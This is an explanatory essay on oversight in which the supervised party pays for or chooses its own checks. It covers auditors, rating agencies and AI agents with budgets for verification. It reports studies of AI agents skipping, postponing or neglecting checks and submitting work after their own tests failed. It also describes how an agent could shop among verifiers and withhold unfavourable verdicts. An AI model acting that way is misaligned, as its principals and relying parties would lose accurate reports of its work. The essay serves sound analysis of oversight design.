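# Oversight in Which the Supervised Agent Pays for or Chooses Its Own Checks

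## What it means to pay for or choose one's own checks

Supervision often relies on checks that the supervised party arranges. Companies hire the auditors who examine their accounts, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and AI developers engage outside evaluators for their models. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, can now arrange checks too. An agent may have a budget, and it may be able to decide which test or reviewer to call, when to call it and what to send. A check arranged this way can still be good, but it can fail in several distinct ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

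This kind of oversight involves four parties. The *supervised agent* is the company or program whose work is checked. The *principal* is the party the agent acts for, and it bears the loss if the work is bad. A company's principal is its shareholders, and a program's is the person or firm that set it to work. The *checker* gives a verdict on the work. It may be an auditor, a rating agency, a software test, a guardrail (a filter that blocks forbidden actions) or a second AI model. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on the verdict, such as an investor, a regulator, a customer or another program. The principal is often a relying party too.

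Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. People delegate work when doing it themselves would cost too much or require knowledge they lack, and that same lack of knowledge makes it hard for them to judge the result. A car owner who cannot repair a gearbox usually cannot tell a good repair from a bad one, so a mechanic with other priorities can do less than he bills for without being caught. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) applies the theory to software. A firm delegates to a program that depends on a model, a data vendor and a wallet operator, each with suppliers of its own, so monitoring one agent comes to mean monitoring a chain. The legal position is simpler in Gong's account, since the person or institution at the top remains responsible and the program does not become a legal person.

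A program's "interests" can be understood as the goals that training and instructions give it, such as finishing a task within budget. Those goals may leave out part of what the principal cares about. The company behind the program has interests in the ordinary sense. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, discuss Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys from competing websites while the shopper stays inside Amazon's app. Users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, and no rule or standard mechanism makes developers disclose such conflicts. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and deploy agents. Without such a duty, a program's choice of checker may reflect its maker's commercial ties as well as its user's wishes.

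A check is the usual remedy for the principal-agent problem because it gives the principal information they lack. But hiring a checker is also a task, and a principal who delegates it to the supervised agent faces the same problem with the hiring.

### Five powers over a check

"It pays for its own audit" can describe very different arrangements. Control over a check consists of at least five powers:

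1. Whether the check happens, and when. A restaurant that can name the day of its hygiene inspection has some of this power even if it cannot refuse the visit.
2. Who does the checking.
3. Who pays, and on what terms. The terms include the size of the fee, whether it depends on the result, and whether more business may follow.
4. What evidence the checker sees.
5. Who sees the verdict, and who can suppress it.

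One party can hold any of these without the rest. A factory may pay a fee to the safety inspector the city sends, but it cannot choose a different inspector, so the inspector has little reason to please it. A coding agent with access to three security scanners on its owner's account pays nothing and gains nothing from a low price, but it can still favour the scanner that most often passes its code. Someone who looked only at who paid would worry about the factory and overlook the coding agent, although the agent is probably the greater concern.

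The last two powers can make a check useless even when the checker is completely honest. If the client picks and pays the inspector, a building contractor may still hold the keys and unlock only the finished rooms. A house seller may pay a good surveyor the normal fee, read that the cellar is damp, and withhold the report. The surveyor did nothing wrong, but the survey doesn't help the buyer, who never learns that it took place.

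These powers also strengthen one another. A seller who can choose among surveyors but must hand over every report gains little by commissioning three surveys. If the seller can also withhold reports, three surveys give three chances of getting a clean report.

### How a software agent comes to hold a budget

The simplest way for an agent to pay for its own checks is from a wallet. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer loads the wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens whose price tracks the dollar, and the agent pays for services as it works without asking a person to approve each purchase. It can pay for fresh data, help from a more capable AI model, or an automated tool that looks for security flaws in code. The security tool is a check bought by the agent whose work it covers. A call to a second model can also be a check if the agent asks that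 model to review its work. Calls to AI models are the largest category of agent purchases, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which relays figures from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. An answer might cost two cents and a piece of generated code eight cents.

Many of these payments travel over x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's HTTP standard set aside in 1997 for a payment system that did not yet exist. Under the x402 specification a purchase runs as follows:

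1. The agent requests something from a server, for instance a verdict on a document.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, with the price, the accepted token and the address to pay.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorization attached.
4. The server, usually through a go-between called a facilitator, verifies the authorization, settles the payment on a blockchain and delivers.

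Here, "verify" refers only to checking the payment. Coinbase offers facilitators' services as two calls, one to verify a payment and one to settle it. In the main version of the scheme, verification covers the payer's signature and balance, the amount, the time window, the match with the server's terms, and a trial run of the transfer. These checks do not cover the quality of what the server sells, so a "verifier" that returned a pass for every document it received would satisfy them as long as its customers' payments were good. x402 also includes a directory where agents can find paid services and compare prices in advance, and an agent that needs a verdict can use it to choose a checker. The specification does not cover managing the buyer's budget.

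Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, addresses a different question, which is whether the user authorized the purchase. It centers on the mandate, a digitally signed permission. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, users approve the exact purchase if they are present. Otherwise, they approve a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. PayPal gives a budget, product categories and timing as examples of constraints. The merchant and the payment parties must then test the purchase against every constraint that applies to them, using deterministic code with no language model involved. The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. AP2's stated aim is to rely on firm proof of intent from all parties instead of guessing intent from a model's output.

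The process has a weakness at the start, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate and AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The user approves the draft on a screen that no language model may operate, but a tired user who signs a loosely worded mandate has authorized whatever fits the wording. AP2 lets implementers define new kinds of constraint, so a firm could in principle add one that requires a passed verification from a named checker.

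Firms can also set limits at the wallet. Gong recommends placing hard rules there, such as spending caps, lists of approved recipients, time windows and a right of revocation, so that they hold even when the agent misbehaves. Such rules cannot establish whether an allowed recipient is appropriate. ERC-8004, a registry for the identity and reputation of agents, is one attempt to help with this. Gong also finds no common standard for the evidence that should accompany an agent's payment, such as the mandate, the quote and the proof of delivery.

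Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task. Luitel notes that AP2 provides part of that link but does not settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

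For payments to a checker, the gaps line up with the five powers:

| Power | What a payment record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and when | The time of each paid check | Checks that the agent could have bought and did not |
| Who checks | The recipient's address | Which other checkers the agent passed over, and why |
| Who pays, on what terms | The payer's address and the amount | Side terms, such as the prospect of more business |
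| What evidence | At most, a description of the service | What the agent sent, and what it held back |
| Who sees the verdict | Nothing | The verdict itself, and whether anyone else received it |

A free check, or one that the agent runs on its own machine, leaves no payment record at all.

The sums involved are still small, and the headline counts exaggerate them. Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against treating such counts as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements across three blockchains, and concluded that most of the volume did not come from agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from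 the ground up* gives an adjusted count of 109.6 million transactions worth roughly $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each. These figures show that software can pay for services by itself, cheaply and often, but they give little indication of how many agents buy checks this way.

### A purchasing agent with $1,000

Suppose a small firm puts $1,000 into a wallet and has a purchasing agent buy parts for a workshop from several suppliers. The firm's payment service pays a supplier only after the agent submits a verdict that the supplier is genuine and the goods match the order. Several verifiers sell these verdicts, and their fees come out of the same $1,000. The agent can use whatever money is left for the rest of its task.

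The firm is the principal, the purchasing agent is the supervised agent, and the payment service is a relying party. The firm has nominally settled the first power by requiring a check before any supplier receives money, but the agent decides when to request a check and how many times. The agent also picks the verifier, pays it with the firm's money, selects the documents to send, and is the only party to see any verdict it does not submit.

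Suppose one verifier charges $60 to telephone the supplier, inspect a sample and read the contract, while another charges $2 to compare the order with the supplier's web page. Both return a pass in the same format, and the payment service accepts either. Choosing the $2 verifier leaves $58 more for parts, so even an honest agent has a clear reason to choose it if its instructions are to get as much of the equipment as possible within budget. The firm bears the loss if the parts are useless.

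A mandate under AP2 could prove that the firm had allowed the purchase. An x402 record could prove that the agent paid the $2 verifier, and even that it had paid a different one an hour earlier, but it would not show that the earlier verifier had returned a fail.

### Why checking becomes the scarce input

The firm could avoid much of this by checking every order itself. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect that fewer and fewer principals will do so. Their argument compares two costs for each task. In its simplest form the model is:

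- cost to automate = *i* / *K*
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate and *K* is the effective scale of computing. On the second line, *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes to learn the truth about an outcome, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. The delay *t* ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture investment. A firm automates a task when the first cost falls below the wage. It can afford to check the result only when the second cost falls below its verification budget, *B*.

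More computing lowers the cost of doing the work but not the cost of verifying it. If an expert charges $60 an hour, the delay is ten hours and the expert's experience level, *S*, is 5, verification costs $120, so with a budget of $100 the task goes unchecked. Doubling computing, *K*, halves the cost of doing the work, but the check still costs $120. The check may even become more expensive, because experts gain experience by doing routine work when they are young. If machines take over that work and nobody pays for practice in its place, *S* falls and the cost of verification rises.

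Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check still get done, because firms have every reason to hand them to machines. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as (1 − τ) × (1 − *s*) × *L*, where *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share of it that someone can affordably verify, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the agents' work matches what people intended. With 1,000 tasks, half of them verified and τ at 0.9, the formula gives 50. If the agents' work grows tenfold to 10,000 tasks while the checkers still manage only 500, the harm grows nineteenfold to 950.

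Under such conditions someone has to ration the checks, and they will do it poorly if they bear only part of the loss. In the model, a firm raises its verification spending until the last dollar saves it a dollar in expected liability. That is the right amount if the firm bears the full cost to society, but too little if it bears only a fraction, and as the fraction approaches zero the verification budget falls to the minimum. Suppose the purchasing agent's $60 check lowers the chance of a useless $500 order from 25 percent to 5 percent. The check saves the firm $100 on average, so it is worth buying. Someone who bore half the loss would count a saving of only $50 and skip it.

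Catalini and colleagues write about partial liability in the context of companies, so applying their point to a software agent is an inference, though it seems a fair one. If the agent's task ends when the payment goes out, a bad batch of parts that arrives two weeks later won't affect its decisions unless its designers found a way to make it count. In that case, a firm that gives the agent the verification budget is leaving the choice of checks to the party with the smallest stake in getting it right.

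The scarcity argument rests on a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends a good deal on what counts as checking. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes fully measurable, as with a test that code either passes or fails, and its cost then falls like that of other execution. The checking that remains is by definition the part that needs human judgement. Readers who expect machines to take over most of that part will find the bottleneck less alarming. Catalini and colleagues respond that a machine checker may share the blind spots of the machine it checks, so that the number of verified tasks rises while actual reliability falls. They represent this effect by a penalty that they assume is large but do not estimate. The argument looks right about the direction of the effect for work whose faults come to light late, but the size of the effect is unknown.

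Cheap automated checks do not settle who controls the checking, and they may make that question more pressing. In the purchasing example, a $2 verdict is easy to get, but one that deserves trust is not. The firm also cannot easily take back the choice of checks one purchase at a time. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87 percent of the payments Chainalysis counted were for less than ten cents. Ten seconds of attention from an employee paid $30 an hour costs over eight cents. Asking a person about a purchase of that size costs about as much as the purchase itself, so the agent tends to end up deciding what to check.

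## Deciding whether a check is run at all

*Selective checking* means that the supervised agent decides whether and when a check takes place. A coding agent, for instance, may choose whether to run tests before it hands over its work. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of this freedom a product gives its agent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 research papers and other public documents on AI agents. Forty clearly showed how the agent used its tools. Only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent before it acted, and only four whether whoever validated the work was independent of the agent. Some agents may have controls that these documents do not disclose.

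### When a check is worth its cost

Assume for now that a check catches every error, and that catching an error avoids the whole loss. The check is then worth running when:

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop. Each update has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, and a check costs $1. An error that gets through costs the shop $1,000, but the agent's scoring system deducts only $10 for it. As with the purchasing agent's $60 check, whether the check is worth running depends on how much of the loss is counted. The check would save the shop $50 on average, but the agent skips it because it would save only 50 cents in the agent's score, less than the check costs.

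The agent will check only if the chance of an error is above 10 percent, whereas the shop wants a check at anything above 0.1 percent. The error rate of most competent work falls between the two. As a result, a better agent can leave the shop worse off. At an error rate of 12 percent, the agent checks every update and the shop loses only the fee. If the agent improves to 8 percent, it stops checking, and the shop loses an average of $80 per update.

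Real checks are sometimes wrong, and an agent can drop a task instead of going ahead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds both possibilities to the rule, for agents that rely on stored notes that may be wrong. In its model, a check has value only if the result could change what the agent does next. Suppose the shop's check is right 90 percent of the time, and dropping an update costs $20. A pass lowers the chance of an error from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and a fail raises it to about 32 percent.

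With $1,000 at stake and no check available, the shop would drop the update, because dropping it costs $20 and going ahead has an expected loss of $50. With the check, the shop goes ahead after a pass and drops the update after a fail, which lowers its expected cost to about $8.80, including the fee. The agent has only $10 at stake, so its expected loss from going ahead after a fail is $3.20 (32 percent of $10), and it would go ahead anyway. The check is therefore worth nothing to the agent, and making checks cheaper won't help much when an agent has almost nothing to lose.

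### One budget for work and checks

The agent's and the shop's thresholds for running a check move further apart when work and checks share one budget, as in the purchasing agent's wallet. Suppose that an extra dollar of work adds $3 to the agent's score. The $1 check now costs the agent $3 in lost work, so it skips the check whenever the chance of an error is below 30 percent, up from 10 percent. The shop can always add a dollar to the budget, so it still wants the check whenever that chance is above 0.1 percent. Even if the shop couldn't add to the budget and also valued the lost work at $3, its threshold would rise only to 0.3 percent.

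*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off in which AI agents pass a long job from one to the next. Each agent has a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The budget has to cover a summary for the next agent, the work itself, a verifier and one retry. Whether the verifier is worth having depends both on how many errors it catches and on how much the work would have gained from the same tokens.

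*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write programs that check other agents' work, shows the same budget pressure in practice. Each agent had a single budget for exploring the task and testing its checking program, and most high-effort runs in two of the task categories used all of it. In their final messages, the agents that wrote eight of the programs admitted that these had never passed a correct solution in testing. In the evaluation, those eight programs rejected all 72 correct solutions they received. The shortage did not directly cause the rejections, because the evaluation had a separate budget, but it could leave an agent unable to finish testing.

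### The case for leaving the decision to the agent

The best argument for selective checking is that the agent knows more about the work than its principal does. The agent did the work, so it may know which steps were routine and which were guesses. A principal who has every step checked pays for many checks of routine steps.

That waste can be large. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of verifying every step a coding agent takes. The total cost was 3.0 to 3.9 times that of an unchecked run when the agent's own model did the verifying, and 2.1 to 2.3 times with a small, locally run verifier. Checks can recover some of this cost by steering the agent to a shorter route. In one worked case with sparse checking, the route had to become 22 percent shorter to cover the cost of self-verification, or 10 percent shorter with a free local verifier. The largest reductions observed were 17 and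 19 percent, for two different models. A few cheap checks may therefore pay for themselves, even without counting the errors they prevent.

Agents can also ration their effort sensibly if they know how much of their budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web with a limited number of searches and page visits. After each step, a Budget Tracker shows the agent how much it has used and how much remains. Without the tracker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6 percent of one set of questions correctly with an allowance of 100 uses per tool. With the tracker, it scored 12.8 percent with an allowance of 10, at 31.3 percent lower cost. Agents without the tracker tended to stop early because they were satisfied with an answer or stuck, unaware that most of their allowance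 was unused.

Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, that adapts its verification to the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step goes through the question's requirements and marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. What happens next depends partly on the money:

- If every requirement is satisfied, the system accepts the answer.
- If several are unverifiable but the line of search looks promising, and the budget allows it, the agent keeps digging.
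- If the step finds a contradiction, or too little budget remains, the agent drops that line and tries another.

So the same doubt can lead an agent to run more checks early in a task and to change direction late in it. That seems reasonable when the agent and its user both want the right answer and have the same limit, as they did here. The experiments do not cover cases where the user bears most of the loss.

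The argument also assumes that agents know where their work is weak, but there is some evidence against this. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the source records for two. One note warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The agents looked up the record for that note in only about one run in five, and they followed the outdated warning in about three in four. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to fetch that record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

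Nakayashiki knew which note mattered, and nobody running a real agent would, but the agents' choices followed a pattern. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) reports that in earlier work with the same set-up, agents concentrated their checks on notes that supported the plan they already had. They picked the critical note 88.7 percent of the time with four lookups, and less often with two. In one version of the task, a single sentence telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action removed most of the errors. It may be worth letting agents choose their own checks, but they seem to need some guidance about where to look.

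### BOBA-BENCH

The fullest evidence on whether agents can tell their good work from their bad work comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). Its benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The requests in a chain follow the order in which the original developers changed their code. An AI model wrote a specification for each request from the tests that the developers had added, and those tests were hidden from the agent.

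The agent received one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and built on the code left from the previous request. It could run any tests it liked and submitted when it thought the work was done. A separate grader then ran the hidden tests. The agent never learned the result, and the next request arrived whether or not the last one had passed. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models through every chain eight times.

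A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. The agents completed 51 percent of the chains on average, and their results ranged from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet agents complete about 95 percent of such requests when given one at a time.

Simple compounding explains much of the drop. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of going wrong at each request, it gets through 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time. Mistakes also led to further mistakes. After an unnoticed mistake, the failure rate on the next request was 18 percentage points higher on average. Part of that increase came from the requests themselves, because hard ones tend to follow hard ones. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code, and the failure rates were 9 to 19 points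 lower. Once agents' code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on it almost as successfully as on code written by people.

The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions. But 59 percent of the submissions that failed the request's own hidden tests followed a clean run of the agent's tests. Submissions after a clean run failed 8.3 percent of the time, against 8.6 percent for all submissions, so a clean run barely predicted whether a submission would pass. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the request asked for.

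In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added three functions to a project at request 8 of a chain. At request 9, in a new conversation, it looked through the project's history, concluded that nothing yet depended on how those functions behaved, and redesigned them. All 41 tests it ran on that part of the project passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

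An AI judge re-examined 1,733 of the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of those failures to hidden benchmark tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The true completion rates are therefore probably somewhat higher, although another model or attempt passed on nearly all the failed requests.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents could catch the mistakes by reviewing finished code. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them correct, and could write and run tests before deciding. They were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones.

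In a further run, whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong, and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model and was statistically clear for seven of the ten. The repairs also did some damage, as the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points. Naming the failed tests helped more. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its misses in one round when it knew which tests had failed, and 16.8 percent when it did not.

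Running one hidden check costs about a tenth of a cent in computing. With a miss rate of 8.6 percent, the check is worth running under the decision rule once catching a mistake saves a little over one cent. But that cost excludes the work of writing and maintaining the tests, and each repair round took between 12 and 98 further calls to the model. For a firm in this position, getting a test that checks what the request required is harder than running it.

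### Conflict of interest or blindness

A check can fail to protect the principal because the agent has a conflict of interest and gains by skipping it, or because the agent runs the check and misses the mistake. Making the check cheaper or having the agent bear more of the loss should reduce the conflict of interest. Neither change would help the agent see a mistake it misses, so the principal would need a check from outside.

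BOBA-BENCH is evidence that agents can fail to see faults in their own work even when they have no evident reason to economize on testing. The agents could make unlimited calls to their models, were not charged for tests, and did not know that their tool time was limited. They tested almost every time and still handed over broken work. The results don't measure how the same agents would behave if they were charged for tests.

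Agents sometimes submit their work even after their own tests report a failure. In at least 43 of 300 sampled misses from earlier runs with five models, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. The agents may have taken the failure for an old and unrelated one, but the count alone does not show why they submitted anyway.

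*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests a third possibility, that agents simply forget to check. It compares 17 ways of organizing checks with seven coding models. The agents ran a recognizable check after only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of the turns in which they edited code, counting only checks made before the next edit or before finishing. This is compatible with the 97 percent in BOBA-BENCH, which counted a request if the agent ran a test at any point. The low rate suggests neglect, but a standing instruction to verify raised success rates by only 3.3 points on one set of tasks and 3.9 on another. Having a second model review the work and send back its findings raised them by 5.9 to 9.5 points and 3.9 to 6.6 points respectively, and added 0 to 25 percent to the cost.

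An outside view did better than a reminder in this comparison, though not by much on the second set of tasks. The tasks and the reviewer's job differed from those in BOBA-BENCH, where reviewers did barely better than chance, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer who sends back comments can be useful without being reliable, because the agent can look into a comment and discard it, whereas a wrong accept or reject is just an error.

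### Checks that an agent may decline

Direct evidence of a conflict of interest would need agents that can decline a check because of what they would give up to run it. The closest experiment from 2026 is *Calibrate-Then-Act*. In one of its games, a prize is hidden in one of several bags, and the agent knows how likely each bag is to hold it. The agent can guess at once or first verify a bag, but each verification takes a turn, and each turn shrinks the prize by a fixed factor. If there are two bags with chances of 60 and 40 percent, guessing at once earns 0.6 of the prize on average. Verifying one bag reveals the answer, so it is worthwhile if a turn leaves 0.9 of the prize, but not if it leaves 0.5. In a coding version, the agent decides whether unit tests are worth running before it commits to an answer. An example run shows it weighing its uncertainty about a file's format against what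 it would give up by running the tests.

This tests whether agents can apply the decision rule. It does not test for a conflict of interest, because the same score penalizes both checking and wrong guesses, which in effect makes the agent its own principal.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) observed a milder form of avoidance in *SWE-Proof*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software bugs and to supply a machine-checked proof that each fix met a specification. The agent could use the proof checker as much or as little as it wanted, but it could not submit without a verified result. In 26.6 percent of runs with one proof checker, the agent had a verified result before it edited the project's code. With two others, the figures were 4.0 and 1.6 percent. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents put off proofs that take a lot of work to complete. An agent that leaves the proof until last is using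 it to certify a decision it has already made, so letting an agent choose when to run a check can weaken the check even if the agent can't refuse it.

Agents also leave checks unused when checking takes almost no effort. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked coding assistants to install research software. Many of the copies came with material that would let a user confirm their origin, such as a digital signature or a signed record of how the software was built. In some copies the signature came from the wrong party, as it would in a forgery. In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this material before installing in only nine trials (0.5 percent), and they never ran a command to verify it. Requiring approval before each command did not change this. In a small additional set of trials with three of the most capable models available,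 the most expensive model, at about $1 per trial, verified nothing.

The assistants had little to gain by skipping the check, and they may never have considered it. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest, even though their task was to install the software and the machine's owner would suffer from a bad copy. Shan did not charge the assistants for the check or vary the consequences they would face for a bad installation.

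No experiment published in 2026 appears to have offered agents a check with a visible price while most of the loss fell on someone else. An experimenter could easily design one that holds the price and the error rate fixed and raises the agent's share of the loss in steps, from 1 percent, as in the shop example, to 100 percent. If agents bought more checks as their share rose, that would be evidence of a conflict of interest. If the number of checks stayed the same, the skipped checks would need another explanation, such as habit.

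## Shopping among checkers for the best verdict

*Shopping* means consulting several checkers, or one checker several times, and showing only the best verdict. An agent can do this if it has some choice of checker and can withhold results. It may mislead its principal this way even if it runs every check the principal could want. Nobody has to lie. Even when every checker is honest and competent, the verdict that reaches the relying party will, on average, be better than the work deserves.

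### The best of several honest verdicts

Suppose the purchasing agent with the $1,000 wallet is dealing with a bogus supplier, and each $2 verifier wrongly passes one bogus supplier in ten. By trying up to five independent verifiers, the agent has about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one pass while spending at most $10.

The payment service receives only that pass. Suppose also that one supplier in five is bogus, and that the verifiers wrongly fail one genuine supplier in ten. If the agent asks one verifier and submits the result, about 2.7 percent of the suppliers that pass are bogus. If it keeps asking until it gets a pass or has tried five verifiers, the share rises to 9.3 percent. A program that is instructed to obtain a pass and has a routine for retrying failures will shop among verifiers even if no one intended it to.

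Graded scores rise in the same way. Suppose each checker is unbiased, with errors that average out to zero. The higher of two scores falls below the true value only if both checkers scored too low, which happens about one time in four. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two scores averages 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of three averages 0.85. The last column below assumes a true score of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 points.

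| Independent checks | Chance of at least one false pass | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 72.8 |
| 3 | 27% | 74.2 |
| 5 | 41% | 75.8 |
| 10 | 65% | 77.7 |

These gains depend on the checkers making different mistakes. Five verifiers that consult the same faulty database make the same errors, so the agent gains nothing by asking all five.

A genuine supplier that was failed by mistake has good reason to want a second opinion, and a relying party that sees five verdicts knows more than one that sees a single verdict. The harm comes when the supplier shows only the best verdict and withholds the other four.

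### Why complex products invite shopping

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, model this kind of shopping in the market for credit ratings. Before auctioning an asset, an issuer can obtain ratings from several agencies and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency reports its honest and unbiased estimate. These estimates nearly coincide for a simple asset, so the issuer has little reason to shop. If the asset is complex enough, the estimates differ widely, and the disclosed ratings are too high even though no agency has inflated its rating.

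Issuers have more reason to shop for ratings when assets are complex, because the ratings have larger errors. Suppose an asset is worth $100, ratings are estimates of that value, and a second rating costs $2. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1, the higher of two ratings exceeds a single one by 56 cents on average, so the second rating isn't worth buying. If the standard deviation is $10, the average gain is $5.64 and the issuer buys it.

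Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, as Skreta and Veldkamp point out, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. This conflict of interest was therefore too old to explain the change by itself. The growing complexity of assets could explain the timing, because it made shopping for ratings profitable.

The model's investors take the ratings they see at face value. If they knew that every issuer bought two ratings and showed the better one, they would pay $5.64 less and no longer overpay on average. But issuers would still gain by shopping as long as their requests for ratings stayed secret. Investors could not tell when an issuer had bought only one rating, so they would make the same deduction. That issuer would receive $94.36 on average, compared with $98 after the extra fee for an issuer that shopped.

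### If every request were visible

Suppose instead that the payment service could see how many verifiers the agent had asked, though not the verdicts it withheld. If the agent asked five and submitted one pass, the service could guess that the other four were fails. With the error rates above, a bogus supplier produces four fails and then a pass 729 times as often as a genuine one does. Even if only one supplier in five is bogus to begin with, the probability that this one is bogus is above 99 percent. A pass that looked reassuring on its own is now strong evidence of fraud, so shopping no longer helps the agent.

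A similar argument applies to graded scores, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers know that a seller has a score but not what it is. If buyers assume that silent sellers average 50, every seller above 50 will disclose their score. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the lowest scorers stay silent. Buyers are then right to treat silence as a sign of a low score.

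The argument holds only if every request is recorded. An agent that can first get a verdict off the record will make its official request only when it expects to pass.

Unravelling also requires that silence have no innocent explanation. Suppose outages unrelated to quality prevent one request in five from producing a score, and buyers cannot tell an outage from a hidden score. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 31, because a seller with a lower score does better to stay silent and let buyers think an outage may have caused the silence.

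Finally, the argument assumes that somebody draws the inference. A payment service whose only rule is to release the money when it receives a valid pass will do so whether the agent requested one check or fifty. This may be the weakest premise for software, since much of the appeal of a machine-readable verdict is that nobody has to think about it.

### Companies that change auditors

Company audits offer some evidence on whether these premises are true. An auditor's opinion tells investors whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and an unfavourable opinion can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Managers who expect an unfavourable opinion therefore have a reason to look for another auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping.

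Early US studies concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. Clive Lennox argued that this comparison is the wrong test. A troubled company might have an 80 percent chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 60 percent chance from another. If it switches, it will probably still get an unfavourable opinion, so the comparison would show no improvement even though switching cut the risk by a quarter.

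Testing for opinion-shopping requires an estimate of the opinion a company would have received had it made the opposite decision about changing auditors. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated this for UK companies, using both those that had changed auditors and those that had kept them. He predicted each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one, and tested whether the difference helped to explain its decision to keep or change auditors. The relationship was highly significant. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as the US studies had done, the effect seemed to disappear.

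*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to US auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17 percent of them. The dismissals attributed to shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than the others. Companies may have waited until they could better predict the old auditor's opinion, or may have wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

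US companies had to report a change of auditor promptly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, together with any disagreements and any modified opinions from the previous two years, and the outgoing auditor had to notify the regulator separately. UK companies did not even have to tell the London Stock Exchange. Lennox expected the US rules to discourage shopping, and cited earlier evidence that share prices fell when a company reported a disagreement with its auditor. Yet he found shopping in both countries, so disclosure of this kind evidently does not end the practice. His estimates don't show how much more shopping there would have been without the rules.

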